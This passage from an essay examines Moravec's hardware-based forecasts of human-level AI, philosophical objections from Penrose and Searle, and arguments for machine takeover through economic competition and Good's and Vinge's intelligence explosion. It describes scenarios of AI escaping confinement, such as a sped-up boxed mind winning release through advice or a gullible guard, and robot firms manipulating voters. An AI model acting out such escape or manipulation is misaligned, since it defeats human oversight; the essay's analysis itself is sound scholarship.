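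His other method applies to any machine. Moravec reasoned that a rock does no computing because its next state is completely predictable, and that a device computes more the harder it is to predict. If a device can move from its present state to any of *N* equally likely states in time *t*, its computing power in bits per second is

power = log₂ *N* / *t*

The PDP-10 took a millionth of a second to execute an instruction, and each instruction was one of about 2^27 possibilities, which gives 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, and correcting for this leaves about 8.5 million bits per second, which Moravec rounded to ten million. His figure of 40 billion neurons for the brain, each switching on or off up to a thousand times a second, gives 40 trillion bits per second. This is four million times the rounded PDP-10 figure, though Moravec called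 the ratio "about a million".

The agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it looks. A device that produces random noise scores very high on this measure because its output is unpredictable, even though it does no useful work. Moravec also corrected the computer's score for wasted variety but not the brain's. Most neurons fire far less often than a thousand times per second, and neighbouring neurons often fire together, so 40 trillion is more of an upper limit than an estimate.

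### From the retina to the whole brain

By the 1990s Moravec had a better method, which compares a piece of the nervous system with a program that does the same job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and robot builders had written programs with a similar function. The retina reports edges and motion at a million points, ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so

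1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and multiplied to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's method assumes efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without copying the individual cells. It no longer treats neurons as switches. His 100 million MIPS, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

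The estimate treats one small region as representative of the whole brain. The retina's wiring is regular and its task is narrow, while other regions store memories, learn and plan, and nobody had programs for those jobs to compare them with. The multiplication is also uncertain. Moravec described a retina of less than one square centimetre, but anatomists measure about ten. With his own figure of half a millimetre for the thickness, the brain is then only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 3 million MIPS. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of volume, with his figure of 100 million neurons in the retina, gives 1 million MIPS.

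Moravec thought that chess supported the higher figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That was a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a different estimate for the brain would have implied a different fraction that was equally plausible.

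Later chess programs weaken the comparison further. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, playing at a level above Kasparov's best rating. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, which by Moravec's conversion is about 300 MIPS. Better software had cut the computing power needed for championship chess by a factor of about 10,000. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was therefore the computing power used by one method of playing chess, and there is no reason to think that the programs Moravec used to estimate the retina's computing power were any closer to the minimum needed.

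### The dates and a thousandfold error

The table combines the essays with the record of his own predictions that Moravec wrote in 2004.

| Estimate made | Basis | Operations per second | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in neurons and circuits | 10^12 | A few billion dollars, about 1984 |
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s | 10^12 | One million dollars, about 1986 |
| 1978 | A million PDP-10s | 10^12 | Ten million dollars, about 2000 |
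| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | $10,000, 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000, before 2030 |

Moravec's 1976 date for intelligent machines was too optimistic about prices, which he expected to fall a hundredfold in five years, but his forecasts moved later mostly because he changed the target. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and by 1998 he was waiting for a machine cheap enough to compete with a human worker. With a budget of $1,000 instead of about three billion dollars, and a hundredfold higher estimate for the brain, each dollar has to buy 300 million times more computing power. That takes 28 doublings, or 42 years at eighteen months each. Counting from 1984, this gives 2026.

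If the estimate for the brain is wrong by some factor, the date moves by

shift = *T* × log₂(factor)

where *T* is the doubling time. For a factor of 1,000 the logarithm is almost exactly 10. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by 20 years, as Farmer and Belin found for their own estimate, or by only 15 or 10 at the later rates.

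An error of a factor of a thousand is quite possible. Moravec put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 100 trillion. If each handled 1,000 signals per second and a computer needed one operation per signal, the total would be 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times his estimate. A $1,000 machine expected in 2030 would then arrive between 2040 and 2050. If his estimate was instead a thousand times too high, the machine had already arrived between 2010 and 2020.

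The formula assumes steady growth, though Moravec allowed for the possibility that growth would not stay steady. He gave 500 MIPS as the power available to a typical AI program in 1998, which is between 17 and 18 doublings short of 100 million MIPS. Computers would reach that level by 2016 if their power doubled every year, in about 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

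### Chemistry, chaos and binary logic

In 1976 Moravec stated the assumptions behind his neuron count: that the brain's processing takes place in neurons and their connections, not in molecules inside the cells; that evolution uses neurons efficiently; and that a neuron is simple enough to describe as either on or off. The last is an idealisation, because a real neuron responds to the timing and chemistry of its inputs, and its response changes with experience.

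Philosophers still object to it. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that signalling in the brain is too chemically complex, too slow and too involved with the rest of the body for yes-or-no logic to capture. This is a good criticism of the on-or-off neuron, but as a criticism of computers it confuses the circuits with what they represent. A computer's circuits are also either on or off, yet engineers use them to simulate chemical reactions, with numbers as precise as the problem requires. If the chemistry matters, a program can include it by using more operations for each neuron, and the formula above converts the extra operations into extra years.

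Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, asks why anyone assumes that digital machines can reproduce a mind. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error grows until the simulation no longer resembles the original. A digital copy of a person's brain would therefore soon have different thoughts from the original. But so would the same brain with slightly different random noise in its cells, and nobody would say it had stopped being a mind. The objection has some force against Moravec's plan to transfer a particular person into a computer, but a takeover requires only machines that think well, whether or not they reproduce a particular human's thoughts.

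### Was hardware the main obstacle?

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disputed the 1976 paper that same year in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought that existing computers could already achieve it if programmed well enough. Both views imply that the missing part was the program. McCarthy also called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false".

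McCarthy suggested a simple test of whether machine vision lacked only speed. A universal machine that is too slow still gets the right answer, but later. At 160 seconds per operation and a thousand layers of cortex, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, someone should have been able to get a computer to understand a photograph by running it over a weekend. Nobody could do this because researchers didn't know what the thousand layers should compute.

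Moravec's best answer is that researchers find programs by experiment, and they cannot experiment much if every attempt takes two days. He compared AI to early aviation, in which designers learned to refine wings only after they had engines strong enough to get a bad aeroplane off the ground. He attributed the field's slow progress to research groups buying cheaper machines as the price of computing fell between 1960 and 1990. They went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Once that power started to double every year, programs began to read text and recognise speech.

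Later events support Moravec on this point, though they do not make McCarthy wrong. Neural networks, which learn from examples, date from the 1950s but became good at recognising photographs only around 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics processors with over a million labelled images. Training produced the contents of the layers, which no programmer had been able to write down. But progress also required new ideas, including the transformer, a 2017 network design on which today's language models depend.

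Moravec was also right about how the machines would learn. In 1998 he predicted that factories would train robot programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in the robots, and copy the results into every robot. AI companies now work this way. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A brain running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would perform about 10^23 in its first thirty years, so the training took about as much computation as 200 brains would perform in that time. A computer that only matched the speed of one brain would not have been enough for this method, but a company has to do the training only once and can then run any number of copies.

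### Hardware and ability in late 2026

Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware has come true, at least for speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, about $1,000 in 1998 money. Its peak speed is roughly 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second, slightly more than his estimate for the brain. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card reaches this speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Larger machines have passed even the higher estimate of 10^17, and the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee exceeded 10^18 operations per second in 2022.

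Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep their usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about a 3,000th of what he allowed. The shortfall matters less than he would have thought. Kimi K2, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion adjustable numbers. At one byte each, they would fill a hundredth of the memory he assigned to a brain.

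The abilities of these machines are harder to compare with a human being's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson judges that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge" (Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*). Paid work is often less well defined. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded in 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

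By this measure, AI is not yet human-equivalent in Moravec's sense, although existing hardware is powerful enough. The rate of improvement also suggests that hardware is not the main obstacle. Computing did not become many times cheaper in those thirteen months, so most of the improvement must have come from better models, better training and larger budgets, with some help from AI in the research.

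The index covers only work that people can do at a computer. For robots, Moravec set out a schedule in 1991:

- 2000 to 2010: general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile, which follow fixed programs and can clean bathrooms or cook meals from fresh ingredients
- 2010 to 2020: robots that learn from success and failure, like a small mammal
- 2020 to 2030: robots that rehearse a task in simulation before they attempt it, perhaps as clever as monkeys
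- 2030 to 2040: robots that reason like people, or better

The robots have fallen behind the forecast, although the methods arrived roughly on time. Engineers now routinely train walking robots in simulation before they walk in the real world. Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025, but the reptile-level household robot forecast for 2010 had still not arrived. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

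The stages also came in a different order from Moravec's schedule for robots, which put reasoning last, after perception and movement. Computers learned to reason well while robots still struggled to work in kitchens. But he had predicted this imbalance in his 1998 essay, where he compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computers. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand, so he thought people were naturally much better at seeing and moving.

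Moravec went too far in *Mind Children* when he suggested that the sensory and motor parts of the brain might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. Combined with his later estimate of the whole brain's computing power, this ratio leaves about 100 MIPS for conscious thought, which a personal computer had in 1997. If that were right, such a computer should reason as well as a person when given the right program. Nobody has found that program, and the models that prove difficult theorems in 2026 run in data centres.

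### Penrose's three positions

These estimates don't matter if no computer can think. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made this objection in a February 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He had just published *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), a book arguing that the mind is not a computer. He admitted that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for readers who believe the mind is a computer, but complained that Moravec never told them this idea was controversial.

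Penrose described three positions that a reasonable person could hold:

| Position | Could a computer do what a brain does? | Would it be conscious? | Could machines take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle's position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penrose's position | No | No | No |

Strong AI is the view that all thought is computation and that any sufficiently elaborate computation produces awareness, whether it runs in a brain, in electronics or in "a system of cogs and wheels". Moravec held this view, which supports both his forecast and his reason for welcoming it, since the machines would then be conscious successors who carry on human culture.

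The Berkeley philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and control a robot just as a person would, but he denied that the simulation would understand or feel anything. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding any of it. A computer also only follows rules for symbols, so Searle concluded that a program alone is not enough for understanding.

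The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and there would still be no understanding anywhere. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the takeover scenario doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle assumes that the answers are perfect. If the questions were about running a company or designing a computer chip, the room would answer them as well as a human expert.

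Searle's argument therefore doesn't refute Moravec's forecast, but it removes the consolation, because people who moved their minds into computers might not survive as conscious beings. Penrose recognized that if Searle is right but engineers act on the strong AI view, computers could overtake people within Moravec's forty years, and the conscious beings on this planet would be "ruled by insentient robots".

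Moravec's surgical procedure includes a safeguard against this. The patient presses a button to switch between a small part of the brain and its simulation, and should notice no difference. Penrose thought that the patient might not notice the loss of a small part anyway, and would notice less and less as more of the conscious self disappeared. An accurate simulation also sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the part it replaces, so the patient will say that everything feels normal whether or not any awareness has been lost. The test can therefore show that the program works, but not whether Moravec or Searle is right.

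Only Penrose's own position rules out the takeover. He held that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can simulate, however fast. If so, computers would never achieve real understanding or insight, and people would continue to guide and motivate society.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's main evidence comes from mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check any proof in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove. For a system *F*, he constructed a statement *G* about whole numbers that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and therefore *G* is true.

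The philosopher John Lucas had used this theorem against mechanical theories of the mind in 1959, and Penrose developed the argument further. In outline it has four steps:

1. Suppose that some computer program, equivalent to a formal system *F*, captures everything that human mathematicians can recognise as true.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are reliable, so they know that *F* is consistent.
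3. They can therefore see that *G* is true.
4. *F* cannot prove *G*, so the program did not capture everything after all.

Most experts reject the argument, usually because of step 2. Gödel proved that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional as easily as a person can. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody knows this about all of their own reasoning. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, learned from Bertrand Russell in 1902 that the axioms on which he had based years of work contradicted each other. Penrose's mathematician, who never makes a mistake, is an idealisation, like Turing's endless tape.

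The theorem also does not apply to a program that sometimes outputs false statements, since such a program is not a consistent system. Turing pointed out in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent. Today's language models produce guesses and errors, and correct some of the errors, as mathematicians do.

Even if the argument worked, a brain would need some physical way to go beyond computation. Penrose correctly notes that mathematics contains exactly defined but noncomputable procedures, so the laws of physics might contain them too. He looks for them in the collapse of the wave function, when a quantum system settles into one definite state, and defended this idea again at a 2024 event (FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*). No experiment has shown that collapse is noncomputable or that neurons use it. Most scientists think quantum mechanics is irrelevant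 to how the brain works, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*.

### The mathematics of 2026

Penrose thought computers would never have mathematical insight, so mathematics is a fair test of his position. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. In August, many of the best-known results were still counterexamples. A program can find a counterexample by guessing until it hits on an object that breaks a rule, and a defender of Penrose could dismiss this as search without insight. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers drew this distinction but added that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well" (The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*).

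On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is the claim that infinitely many points all lie on one line, so finding a single object by luck could not prove it. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems because a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

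The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, specialists had confirmed that it proved the right statement without extra assumptions, and that several independently written checking programs accepted it (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

Alpöge's part in the work complicates the test. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he described choosing two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them, the kind of guidance Penrose expected people to go on providing. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. One was to chain together operations whose number grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

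OpenAI had announced in October that one of its models had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this proof relied on many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together, while Claude's looked completely different at first glance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

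None of this strictly refutes the argument from Gödel, because Lean is a formal system and Gödel's theorem concerns statements that such a system cannot prove. In principle, a computer that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, without any insight. In practice the list is far too long, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. The model therefore has to pick out promising steps, which Penrose thought required noncomputable insight in people. As far as anyone knows, human mathematicians have not proved anything beyond the reach of formal systems either, so even if they have a noncomputable ability, it has not given them theorems that a computer could not prove.

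Penrose can reply that the computer doesn't understand what it has proved. He has long distinguished computation from understanding. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he accepted that computers can do many things people cannot, but said that knowing what a computation means and what it is for takes understanding. He thinks understanding requires consciousness. In a more recent interview, as summarised by TubeGraph, he suggested "artificial cleverness" as a better name for AI and compared AI to students who repeat what they have learned without understanding it.

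Several mathematicians also separate proofs from understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That includes Alpöge, whom the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised for releasing the proof without fully understanding it (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*, 2026).

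But this evidence is about what people understand, not what Claude understands. If understanding means being able to explain an idea, answer questions about it and use it in a new problem, then AI models understand a good deal. Aaronson notes that they discuss even Gödel's theorem better than most people do, although nobody gave them a special ability to reason about themselves. If understanding instead means being aware of what the symbols stand for, no theorem can show whether a machine has it. Aaronson therefore thinks that Penrose was wrong about what AI could do but might still be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.

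That reply lets Penrose keep his theory of consciousness, but the theory no longer rules out the takeover. Searle's position allows for a machine that proves theorems, designs computers and runs companies without being aware of anything. To rule out the takeover, Penrose would have to show that people can do things computers cannot, and that control over the future depends on those things. Robots still fail at many physical tasks, and AI agents failed at more than half of the freelance projects in November 2026. Nobody has given a reason to think noncomputable physics explains those failures, and the failure rate has been falling quickly.

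## Takeover through competition and self-improvement

A machine can match human ability and still control nothing, because it may remain a tool or cost too much to run. Moravec added an argument from economics and evolution to explain how capable machines would take over. The British mathematician I. J. Good, and later Vinge, described a faster takeover, in which machines improve themselves so quickly that people lose control before a long competition could decide the outcome.

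### Moravec's argument in six steps

Moravec did not number his premises, but both versions of his 1970s essay contain the same steps:

1. Machines will be able to do any job that people do.
2. They will cost less to make and maintain, work without rest and suit their tasks better, so employers will use more of them.
3. They will improve faster than people, because they can work as the engineers who design their successors.
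4. Societies that use them will outgrow societies that refuse.
5. In space, robot factories will make more robots without any people.
6. Machines will therefore do a growing share of everything, and the future will belong to them.

For the second step, Moravec compared two space programmes. Apollo put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, and Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion. He admitted that machines would have the full advantage only once they were as capable as people. For the third, he noted that animals evolved with about 100 million years between significant changes, while machines were making similar advances in decades.

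The fourth step explains why people would go along with their own replacement. Moravec wrote that if the United States stopped developing technology, it would soon fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. If two economies start at the same size, one that grows 5 percent a year will be about 18 times as large after a century as one that grows 2 percent. But the slower economy also grows, and falling behind does not by itself make it disappear. The Amish, for example, refuse much modern technology and live among far richer neighbours. Refusing technology is fatal only if the faster-growing society also conquers the slower one or takes resources that it needs. Moravec includes conquest in his Soviet example but not in his general claim about growth.

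He also considered the whole human race refusing and thought this would end in extinction, since a deadly virus, an asteroid or an exploding star would arrive sooner or later. This is an argument against stopping forever, but a weak one against a delay. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, so a pause of fifty years would add a risk of roughly one in 10,000 from such an impact.

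The laboratories faced this choice in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading developers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were then improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that wants everyone to slow down but keeps going until they do is behaving as Moravec's fourth step predicts. It is also asking for a temporary agreement among competitors, which Moravec hardly discussed.

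### From numbers to control

The sixth step has a gap. If the number of people grows at a rate *g* and the number of machines at a faster rate *m*, the ratio of people to machines shrinks in proportion to

e^(−(*m* − *g*)*t*)

and approaches zero even if there are more people every year. Moravec accepted in 1978 that humans would not necessarily become fewer. Electric motors already outnumber people, and nobody has lost control of the future to them. Machines must also make the important decisions, or own what they produce.

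*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how machines might take over, in a scenario that is surprisingly mild for its first hundred years. As robots replace workers, wages stop flowing to consumers and money piles up in the automated industries. Voters respond by taxing those industries. Moravec suggested extending American pensions by lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Around 2050, robots do all the work, but people keep the vote and robots never get it. The law requires every robot corporation to have human rights and anti-trust rules built into its motives, along with "police clauses" that make lawful corporations act together against any that go wrong.

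Two kinds of competition weaken this arrangement. Communities compete for robot companies, so one that taxes too heavily drives them away and loses its income. The companies also compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec expected them to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters would keep their legal powers, but the companies would influence how voters wanted to use them. People could lose control this way without any robot breaking a law, though Moravec treated it as a side effect of good service.

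In Moravec's scenario, the open takeover happens in space. Some companies there lose their parent firms on Earth, and some humans choose to become machines, which requires them to give up their legal standing and leave the planet. Moravec called both groups "Exes". No voters supervise them, so their built-in laws weaken as they redesign themselves, and an Ex that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten".

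The fifth step therefore adds robots and also removes the customers and voters who restrained them. But it requires factories with full closure, which need no chips or other parts from Earth.

### Genetic takeover

By 1987 Moravec had found a biological model for his argument. Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, wanted to explain how life could have started when its hereditary molecules are so hard to make without life. An earlier, simpler hereditary material would solve the problem, but then organisms must have switched from one material to another. If the new material had to be a modification of the old, every intermediate stage would have needed machinery that could still read the old genes. *The Origin of Life* describes Cairns-Smith's solution, in which the old genes can direct the manufacture of a quite different substance that later becomes hereditary itself.

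He proposed clay as the first material. As a clay crystal grows, it may repeat the defects in its structure, and when it breaks, the pieces keep the pattern. Some patterns would help crystals grow or survive. Some might also attract organic molecules that helped the clay, perhaps by stabilising it. If one kind of organic molecule then began to copy itself, it could store information more efficiently than the clay and eventually no longer need it.

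Moravec (1987), in *Human Culture*, brought the idea to the first artificial life workshop, and the paper appeared in print in 1989. He opened *Mind Children* with it as well. The parallel runs as follows:

| | Cairns-Smith | Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| Old carrier of heredity | Defects in clay crystals | Human genes |
| What it produces | Organic molecules | Culture, including machines |
| Why the product first spreads | It helps the clay | It helps people |
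| When the takeover is complete | The molecules copy themselves without clay | Machines maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without people |

Moravec wrote that DNA would then be "out of a job", but he recognised that culture in 1988 still depended completely on human beings. The biologist Richard Dawkins also saw the parallel. In passages collected in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a page of references to the chemist's work, Dawkins speculates that computers would lead any new takeover of this kind.

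The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry accepted the clay theory's claim that clay crystals multiply, but found no convincing demonstration that the crystals pass on their defects. The physicist Paul Davies also saw very little experimental support for the theory, though he considered the principle of genetic takeover sound. Moravec can still use the principle, because culture did begin as a product of organisms with genes, but without the clay theory he has no established case in which a product went on to replace what made it.

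### What machines inherit and who selects them

Natural selection needs heredity, variation and differences in survival. Machines have very exact heredity, because a company can copy a program or a trained model without error. But copying the file does not produce a machine to run it. Evolving Thoughts' *dreams of memes and replicator machines* argues that evolution requires whole working systems to reproduce, not just information to be copied. For an AI model, that system includes chips, power stations and the factories that build them.

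In 2026 this system reproduces only with human help. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Thousands of other suppliers depend on human technicians. Butler's answer from 1872 still applies, since plants reproduce even though they need bees. Machines that depend on people can still evolve, but that dependence affects what they evolve into, just as flowers that need bees have come to suit bees.

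Variation among machines is mostly deliberate. Moravec's example was the radio, which went from vacuum tubes to transistors while keeping the same circuit design, whereas no animal species could switch to iron bones in one generation. He still expected selection to ultimately decide the outcome in space, because no designer can foresee the behaviour of something more complex than itself. Each Ex would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles beneath its changing design, and the constitutions that worked best would spread. He compared these constitutions to both DNA and a moral code.

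On Earth, buyers, companies and regulators select machines. This is more like dog breeding than natural selection in the wild, and it should favour machines that please people. Vinge argued that competition would instead favour more dangerous machines, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able. Both effects are probably real. Buyers quickly notice whether a machine does its job, but they cannot easily tell how it would behave in a new situation. Their choices therefore favour visibly useful machines, but it is much less certain that they favour loyal ones.

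Another objection is that human genes keep culture "on a leash". If some part of culture reduces the number of children people have, genes that make people more selective about what they learn should spread. The blog On Memetics rejects this because Cairns-Smith showed how a takeover could happen, but showing that a takeover is possible doesn't show that culture will escape genetic control. A better answer is that genetic change is too slow to do much in the period Moravec's forecast covers, which is about fifty years, or two human generations. People who dislike the result would have to stop it by political means.

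### Copying minds into machines

Moravec proposed a way for people who did not want to be left behind to join the machines. He rejected genetic engineering because it amounts to building robots out of protein, which works only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Moving a living brain into an artificial body would leave its intelligence as limited as before, so he preferred to replace the brain with a program, using the surgical procedure described earlier.

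The program could then run a thousand times faster than the brain, so that a year would feel like a millennium. The person could store spare copies in case of accidents, travel by laser beam between computers, or run two copies and later merge their memories. People could also exchange memories and skills, and Moravec expected an overwhelming temptation to swap one's own abilities for better ones. In the long run, a person would remember mostly other people's experiences, and individuals would dissolve into "larger, communal egos", which begins to defeat the proposal's purpose. Moravec extended the proposal to dolphins, elephants and squid.

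People who had their brains copied into software would still have to compete with the machines. A program that reproduces a brain connection by connection might need a thousand times as much computing power as Moravec allowed for a machine that only does the brain's work, and would then cost a thousand times as much to run. Moravec's surgeon reduces the computing needed by merging groups of simulated neurons into more efficient programs, but each merger makes the copy less like the original brain and more like the machines it competes with.

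Nobody is close to trying this on a human. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They had to slice the brain to map it, whereas Moravec's patient stays awake and unharmed.

### The intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described the second route, self-improvement, before Moravec's work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He wrote that this would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

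Good's better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and those could design better ones still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it would probably be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

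The definition guarantees that the machine is a superior designer. It does not guarantee an explosion, because that depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose the first machine needs *T* years to design its successor, and each later generation needs only a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. The total time for all generations is

*T* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *T* / (1 − *r*)

if *r* is less than 1. With *T* = 2 years and *r* = 0.5, endless generations fit into four years. With *r* = 0.9 they take twenty, and at *r* = 1 or above there is no explosion. The size of the improvements matters too. If the first generation gains 10 percent and every later gain is half the one before, the machines never become more than about 21 percent better, however many generations there are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated Good's argument in these terms, as a question of what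 returns a mind earns when it reinvests its own work. Good gave no estimate of them.

The endless series is also an idealisation, because testing a real design takes some minimum time and manufacturing a new chip takes months, however fast its designer thinks.

Vinge took over Good's argument and applied the word "singularity" to the event, which von Neumann had already used in a conversation about accelerating progress. He saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence:

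- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

The first three paths depend mainly on better hardware. Vinge thought the third was probably easier than pure AI because human minds already exist and need only extending. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, with four years of that range left, the first path is far ahead of the others.

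Drexler had hoped to confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge responded by imagining a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. In one of their weeks, the prisoner would have 19,000 years to devise helpful advice that would also lead to its release. This assumes that thinking time is the main limit. The prisoner would still receive only a week's worth of information from outside and could not speed up experiments there. That would greatly slow its science but might not prevent an escape, which could require only one gullible guard. Vinge called such a sped-up mind "weakly" superhuman. A dog's mind would not reach human insights even if it ran for a thousand years, and he expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from people about as much as people differ from dogs.

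Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that people rule over other animals because they are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would rule over people. This supplies a missing reason why greater ability would lead to control, but it relies on an imperfect analogy, since no other animal designed humans or decided what they would want. In 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in Warwick's arm, a small step along Vinge's third path to superhuman intelligence, which was to link people closely with computers.

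Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, expected a war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people who wanted to stop them. He thought billions might die before the machines took any action. He assumed that those who refused the machines would do so violently, whereas Moravec expected that they would mostly fall behind.

### Lanier's brittle software

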